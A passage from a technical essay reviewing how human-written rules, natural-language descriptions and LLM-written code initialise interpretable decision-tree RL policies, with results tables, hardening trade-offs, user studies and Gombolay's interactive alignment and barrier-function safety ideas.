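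Workers on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, supplied 400 policies. Half were for a taxi choosing between a city with traffic and a village where passengers may be slow to appear, and half were for a car on a three-lane highway. Each person first built a tree from a list of tests and actions, then described it in words. The descriptions averaged 81 words for the taxi and 92 for the highway.

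A neural network called HAN2Tree learned to turn the descriptions back into trees. It reads a description word by word and sentence by sentence, then generates the tree one node at a time, adding two branches at each test. A lookup table converts each test into weights and a comparator, and PPO trains the resulting soft tree.

HAN2Tree reproduced the entire tree correctly for 86.30% of taxi descriptions and 80.38% of highway descriptions. Seq2Tree, a simpler existing design, did almost as well, with 86.04% and 80.11%. Both sets of figures are probably too high. Tambwekar and colleagues expanded the 400 descriptions to nearly 2,000 by replacing words with synonyms and by translating text into another language and back. They split the data into training and validation sets only afterward, so a validation example could be a reworded copy of one the network had trained on. They also acknowledge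 that people who have just built a tree tend to write sentences that follow its structure, and that descriptions collected in everyday settings might be harder to translate.

The reinforcement learning results give little sign that the translated rules were needed. These are the best average rewards over any 100 consecutive episodes:

| Starting point | Taxi | Highway |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 8.22 ± 0.04 | −0.36 ± 0.30 |
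| Random soft tree | 8.26 ± 0.12 | 9.81 ± 0.43 |
| Tree from language | 8.79 ± 0.17 | 10.00 ± 0.41 |

The language-based trees scored slightly higher than random ones, but on the highway the difference was smaller than the error in either score. The comparison also favors the language-based trees, because their scores come from the best five of 10 to 15. An earlier version of the paper, *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning* (2021), plotted only the best of 15 to 25. The large gap on the highway was between soft trees of either kind and the ordinary network.

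This fits the pattern in the ProLoNet experiments. Rules made a large difference in StarCraft, where random agents hardly ever succeeded, but little difference in tasks that a random tree could learn anyway. Taxi and highway are among the easier tasks, so experiments on them could show that language does not harm learning but were unlikely to show a large benefit.

HAN2Tree could still choose only from a vocabulary of 20 items per task, which the researchers had fixed in advance. If a person described a useful test outside that list, HAN2Tree could not add it to the tree.

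### When a language model writes the rules

Large language models can remove this restriction because they can write code. Given a description of the inputs, a model can write its own tests, choose the thresholds and assemble a complete policy, so perhaps no person has to supply the rules.

Duong, Yang and Zhang (2025), in *Improving the Data-efficiency of Reinforcement Learning by Warm-starting with LLM*, used a language model's policy to collect experience, then started a reinforcement learning algorithm from that experience. Their method, LORO, earned up to four times the cumulative reward of reinforcement learning alone on standard tasks including cart pole. It also outperformed the language model's policy alone. Unlike a ProLoNet, LORO passes on knowledge through data, so the learner does not have to be a tree.

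*CAMEL* (2025) describes a system closer to hand-written rules. A language model reads the documentation for a simulated robot and writes a Python function with fixed parameters, which then guides reinforcement learning. The function can output exact torques, which a ProLoNet can't do. The model writes several candidate functions, and human experts watch a video of one episode of each and choose the best. They don't rely on the score alone because an unsteady attempt to move forward may score lower than a policy that is further from the right solution. Recognizing a promising candidate probably takes people less effort than writing one.

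More recent systems also replace the reinforcement learning that follows the warm start. *When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?* (2026) introduces PromptPO, which gives a language model the states, actions and reward function in Python. The model writes several policies, the system tests them, and the model starts the next round from the best one. The paper presents this as a competitive alternative to standard reinforcement learning in many familiar tasks. *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?* (2026) lets coding agents such as Codex and Claude Code read the simulation's source code. The agent works out the rules of the environment, writes a policy and revises it after test runs. It can also fit a decision tree to the data it has collected.

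These methods weaken one of the main reasons ProLoNets use a soft tree, which is that gradients can't adjust an ordinary if-then program. A language model can edit the program directly, adding a missing condition or moving a threshold, and the result is still a program. Numerical search is another option. *Code to Control* (2026) describes writing a program with adjustable parameters and tuning them with a method related to random search, which tries small random changes and needs no gradients.

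Human knowledge is still useful where a written description leaves something out. Source code gives a coding agent a nearly complete account of a simulated world, but no such file exists for a real wildfire or a factory floor. *Learning and Transferring Closed-Loop Robot Software* (2026) describes a robot system that starts with a program based on a few demonstrations, then improves the program by running it. The paper also warns that the program's branches may fit the original task too closely to help with a new one. A person who knows both tasks might be able to say which branches to keep.

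## Reading and correcting the policy: human specification in Gombolay's view of safe learning

A new ProLoNet is a translation of rules that a person wrote and can read, but the translation becomes less accurate as training changes the network's parameters. Silva and Gombolay tracked this drift in cart pole, lunar lander and the zerglings minigame by saving copies of the network during training. For each copy, they computed the mean squared difference from the starting network, separately for weights, comparators and leaves. They found that the policies kept moving away from their starting points.

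In the full game of StarCraft II, smaller trees improved while staying close to the initial policy. Trees with too many parameters often got worse quickly, presumably because small changes to many parameters add up.

These distances are a poor measure of whether the rules survived. Doubling a node's weights and comparator while halving its confidence parameter α leaves its output unchanged but counts as drift. Moving the comparator of a pole-angle test from 0 to 0.1 gives a squared difference of only 0.01 but shifts the dividing line by almost 6 degrees, about half the tilt that ends an episode. Silva and Gombolay also never tested whether people could read a trained ProLoNet; their wildfire study measured only reward.

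### Turning a soft tree into a hard one

Reading a trained soft tree takes a lot of arithmetic. The lunar lander ProLoNet had 14 decision nodes and 15 leaves. With eight inputs and four actions, it had 112 node weights, 14 comparators and 60 leaf weights. After training, each node's test may mix all eight inputs. A person would have to compute all 14 tests and combine all 15 leaves to work out a single action.

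Silva and colleagues therefore convert the soft tree into a hard tree after training. This conversion, which later papers call crispification and which is easier to call hardening, has four steps:

1. In each decision node, keep the input with the largest weight and drop the others.
2. Divide the comparator by that weight to get a threshold in the input's own units.
3. Replace the value between 0 and 1 with a plain yes or no.
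4. In each leaf, keep only the action with the largest weight.

As printed, their formula ignores negative weights, which would be a problem for a ProLoNet whose "less than" tests have a weight of −1. *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving* (Paleja, Niu and colleagues, 2022) describes the same procedure using the weight's absolute value, which avoids this problem.

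Suppose training leaves a node with w = [0.9, 0.1, −0.6, 0.3] and c = 0.2. Hardening keeps only the first input and sets the threshold at 0.2 / 0.9, so the test becomes "is the first input above 0.22?" The state x = [1, 0, 1.5, 0] passes this test. In the soft node, however, the weighted sum is 0.9 × 1 − 0.6 × 1.5 = 0, which is below the comparator c. With α = 1, the node outputs σ(−0.2) = 0.45, which leans toward no. The results differ because hardening discarded the third input, which had canceled out the first.

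The input with the largest weight may not be the most important one. In cart pole, the pole's angle stays within about 0.21 radians, so a weight of 2 on the angle can contribute at most 0.42, while a weight of 0.5 on the cart's position can contribute up to 1.2. Hardening would still keep the angle because its weight is larger.

A hard tree can also choose a different action from the soft tree even when all its tests agree with the soft version. Suppose the first test has a value of 0.6. If it is false, the tree goes right. If it is true, a second test, also at 0.6, sends the tree left if true and right if false. In the soft tree, the "left" leaf has a share of 0.36 and the two "right" leaves have a combined share of 0.64, so the tree favors right. The hard tree treats both tests as true and goes left.

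### What hardening costs

Silva and colleagues measured the loss in four tasks, using soft trees that did not start from human rules. They also fitted an ordinary decision tree to the choices of the best policy in each task. These are the average rewards:

| Task | Soft tree | Same tree, hardened | Tree fitted to the best policy's choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart pole | 500 | 499.5 | 66.3 |
| Lunar lander | 97.9 | −88 | −280.9 |
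| Wildfire tracking | −32.0 | −36.4 | −67.9 |
| Zerglings minigame | 6.6 | 4.2 | −3.0 |

Hardening cost almost nothing in cart pole and ruined the lunar lander policy. It still beat fitting a new tree in every task.

The cart pole result may have been lucky. When Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) hardened soft trees for the same task in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, the average reward fell from 500 to 128. On a pendulum swing-up task, it fell from −310 to −1,343. The loss evidently depends on the particular trained tree as well as the task, so anyone relying on a hardened tree needs to test that tree.

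A ProLoNet might harden better than these trees, because its tests usually start with one input each and the weights on the other inputs may stay small. Silva and Gombolay don't report having checked this.

### Training the tree in its readable form

The alternative is to keep the tree hard throughout training. Paleja, Silva, Gombolay and colleagues did this with Interpretable Continuous Control Trees (ICCTs). Each node stores a weight for every input but uses only the largest, and it rounds its result to yes or no before the agent acts. Rounding normally blocks gradients, so the program uses the "straight-through" trick, which ignores the rounding step when computing the gradient. The update is approximate, but it adjusts the policy the agent actually follows.

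ICCTs also remove the restriction to discrete actions. A leaf can hold a short formula for a quantity such as engine thrust. For example, one lunar lander tree sets the main engine to 2.1 times the craft's angle plus 0.2 when the left leg is off the ground, the horizontal velocity is above −0.07 and the craft is rotating in the positive direction.

For comparison, the researchers adapted the ProLoNet framework to continuous actions and hardened it after training. The table uses the simplest ICCTs, whose leaves hold fixed values, so that the trees are equally easy to read.

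| Task | Soft tree | Hardened after training | ICCT with fixed leaves | Best ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 1,000 | 5 | 984 | 1,000 |
| Lunar lander | 226 | −452 | 192 | 299 |
| Driving on a multi-lane ring | 1,248 | 665 | 1,272 | 1,240 |

ICCTs with formulas in the leaves reached 300 in lunar lander and 1,281 on the ring. The paper's headline 33% advantage over neural networks in driving is an average over three networks, one of them very small, and the advantage over the best of the three was about 3%.

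Marton and colleagues took a similar approach with SYMPOL, which trains a hard tree using PPO and the same straight-through trick. SYMPOL scored 500 on cart pole and −323 on the pendulum, close to the soft trees before hardening. On lunar lander it scored −57, better than the soft tree's −124 but far below an ordinary network's 241. Training a hard tree directly avoids the conversion loss, but a small tree with one input per test may still be too simple for the task. *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) instead repeatedly improves a hard tree with methods for fitting trees to data. In 4 of 17 tasks, a decision tree method outperformed the neural networks.

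ICCTs and SYMPOL learn their tests from scratch, but their designs don't seem to rule out starting from human-written rules. A tree that started this way would avoid the vague nodes that weaken the rules in a new ProLoNet, and it would stay readable as it learned.

### Can people follow the trees?

Silva and colleagues gave 15 people three cart pole policies: a hardened tree, a rule list (a tree in which every "yes" leads straight to an action) and a neural network with its weights simplified to ease the arithmetic. For each policy, participants predicted the agent's action in five states and then rated how understandable and usable the policy was. They rated the tree and the list significantly higher than the network and finished significantly faster with them (p < 0.0001 in each case). When participants later saw the full network, they consistently said they would have given up on it. The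 paper reports ratings and times, but not how many predictions were right.

In *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023), an extended version of the ICCT paper, Paleja, Chen and colleagues measured how accurately and quickly 34 people could calculate a driving policy's acceleration and lane changes from a tree, a written paragraph of the same rules, or a neural network. Compared with the network, people were more accurate with the tree (p < 0.05) and faster with either the tree or the paragraph (p < 0.001). The tree and the paragraph did not differ significantly, so someone unfamiliar with tree diagrams could read the text instead. Neither practice nor a picture of the traffic improved performance.

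Both studies tested whether people could trace one decision through a small hard tree, not whether they could spot a dangerous rule. Their results also don't apply to a soft ProLoNet.

### What reading can reveal

Some examples suggest that reading a policy can expose problems that its reward doesn't show. The best hardened tree in Silva and colleagues' wildfire task never flew south or east, which worked because the simulated fires always spread from southeast to northwest. A firefighter who read the tree would see that it could fail if the wind changed.

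Marton and colleagues made a similar discovery about an agent that had to reach a goal in a small grid world while avoiding lava. The agent succeeded every time, but its tree showed that it had learned only to follow the wall and not step into lava, without looking for the goal. When the researchers moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck. They retrained it with random positions, and the new policy solved the task. Neural networks failed in the same way, but nobody could have seen the problem by looking at their weights.

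A readable policy can still be unsafe, so someone has to notice its faults and correct them. In a simulation of Interstate 94 in Michigan, Paleja and colleagues trained an ICCT with four leaves and one input per formula. It made 30 unsafe lane changes in ten episodes. Neither a four-leaf tree with two inputs per formula nor a medium-sized neural network made any.

### Gombolay's account of alignment

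Correction by people is central to the position that Gombolay (2024) set out in *Human-Robot Alignment through Interactivity and Interpretability*, a paper for the IJCAI conference. He distinguishes two kinds of alignment between robots and people:

- Aligning behavior means producing a policy whose actions are what the person would want, given what the robot observes. It concerns the means.
- Aligning values means working out the goals and limits that describe the outcomes the person wants.

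Gombolay argues that robots need both the right goal and the right way of pursuing it. A drone might track a fire well but fly so low that it endangers a crew, or it might fly exactly as a firefighter would but track the wrong fire.

In Gombolay's account, people teach the robot through demonstrations, language or simple programming tools. The robot then shows them what it has learned, preferably in a form such as a decision tree, and they correct it. He says watching the robot is not enough, and cites an experiment in which people got worse at teaching when they could only observe its attempts.

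Gombolay does not cite ProLoNets in the paper, so including them in this account is an inference, based on shared aims. He criticizes reinforcement learning for starting *tabula rasa*, without prior knowledge to guide exploration, which is the problem ProLoNets address. He does cite their natural-language successor as an example of teaching through language, and the companion paper as a way to learn readable policies.

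ProLoNets cover only part of what Gombolay asks for. In his formal problem, the robot isn't given a reward function. The reward is hidden in the teacher's mind, so the robot has to infer what the teacher wants. A ProLoNet starts with behavior from a person's rules, but training then follows a reward written by whoever programmed the task, even if that reward conflicts with the rules.

Oregon State University's announcement of a seminar by Gombolay, *Value Alignment and Safety via Interactive and Explainable Human-Robot Learning*, connects this work to generative AI. In the abstract, he describes misaligned models as a starker threat once they control physical robots. He says the aim is both to align learned behavior and to verify its properties.

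### Why a warm start can't enforce a safety rule

The wildfire simulation shows how training could remove a safety rule. The drones earn the most reward directly above the fires. If a participant had added a rule that a drone must move away when it comes within 20 squares of a fire, the drone would lose reward each time it obeyed, and policy gradient would make obeying less likely. Even before training, the softmax would let the drone disobey fairly often. This flexibility is useful for a warm start because it lets training correct bad rules, but the same updates would also weaken a safety rule that reduces reward.

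A constraint has to hold whatever the reward is. Gombolay cites a method called SECURE, which learns a person's preferences and limits from demonstrations and represents the limits as barrier functions. A barrier function h assigns a number to each state, and safe states have values of zero or more. In a common version, a shield allows an action only if

$$h(s_{t+1}) \ge (1-\kappa)\,h(s_t), \qquad 0 < \kappa \le 1$$

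If h starts at zero or above, this condition keeps it there. For the drone, h could be its distance from the fire in squares, minus 20. At 40 squares, h is 20. With κ = 0.25, h must be at least 15 after the next step, so the drone can move at most five squares closer. The shield blocks or changes any action that would break the condition, however high the action's expected reward.

This protection depends on having the right barrier and predicting the next state correctly. SECURE learns its barriers from people, so it could learn the wrong barrier from poor demonstrations.

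A hard tree offers a simpler safeguard for some rules. The programmer could put the safety test at the top, connect it to a leaf with the safe action, and keep both fixed during training. The agent would then take that action whenever the test was true. The safeguard would be weaker in a soft tree, because the other leaves still have some influence. A hard tree is also easier to check after training. Paleja and colleagues show that the time to verify an ICCT grows in proportion to its size, although they leave safety guarantees and constraints from users to future work.

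### When people can't state their rules

Gombolay himself reports several reasons why human specification is difficult. People often describe their own decisions inaccurately, and experts in fields such as healthcare may not think in rules they could put into words. Experts also differ from one another. Airline pilots flew the same task so differently that learning a separate policy for each pilot was more practical than pooling their data.

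These findings barely weaken the case for warm starts. A ProLoNet's first rules only have to be good enough to produce some useful experience, and training on the reward can correct the rest. The findings are a bigger problem for alignment, where the rules are supposed to record what the person wants. If a nurse leaves out a precaution that she takes without thinking, and the reward omits it too, training gives the policy no incentive to add it.

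Showing people the learned policy could help, because they may recognize a mistake in a rule even if they could not have written the rule themselves. But Gombolay concedes that it is difficult to explain complex behavior precisely with a sparse model. He also notes that explanations help some groups and hinder others, and that people sometimes prefer explanations that serve them badly.

### Letting people edit the tree

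Paleja, Munje and colleagues, including Gombolay, tested the full cycle of reading and correcting a policy with 50 participants in *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (2024). Each participant played several rounds with an AI teammate in Overcooked-AI, a game in which two cooks prepare and deliver soups. Some could see the teammate's policy as a hard tree and edit it on screen between rounds.

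The researchers made the trees easier to read by using yes-or-no facts about the kitchen as inputs and whole tasks, such as "get an onion", as actions. They also removed branches the agent could never reach. They kept some randomness in the leaves because trees with one fixed action per leaf did not train as well. A participant could therefore read how likely each action was, but not always predict which one the teammate would take.

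Teams whose human member could change the tree improved significantly over the rounds and outperformed teams with a readable tree that nobody could edit. But teammates controlled by ordinary neural networks were easier to train and led to better team performance. Readability reduced performance here even though the trees were hard from the start and so lost nothing through conversion.

Every approach also did worse than a simple hand-written program for cooperation. In one kitchen, two programmed cooks who passed each other ingredients scored 408, while two who worked separately scored 306. Existing agents trained by reinforcement learning tended to work separately instead of learning to pass ingredients, and people who played with them scored little more than the programmed cooks who worked separately.

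Paleja and colleagues started with evenly branching trees, without that strategy built in, and used reinforcement learning to find the tests and actions. A ProLoNet-style start would have put the cooperative program into the tree before training, and participants could then have adapted it to how they liked to play.
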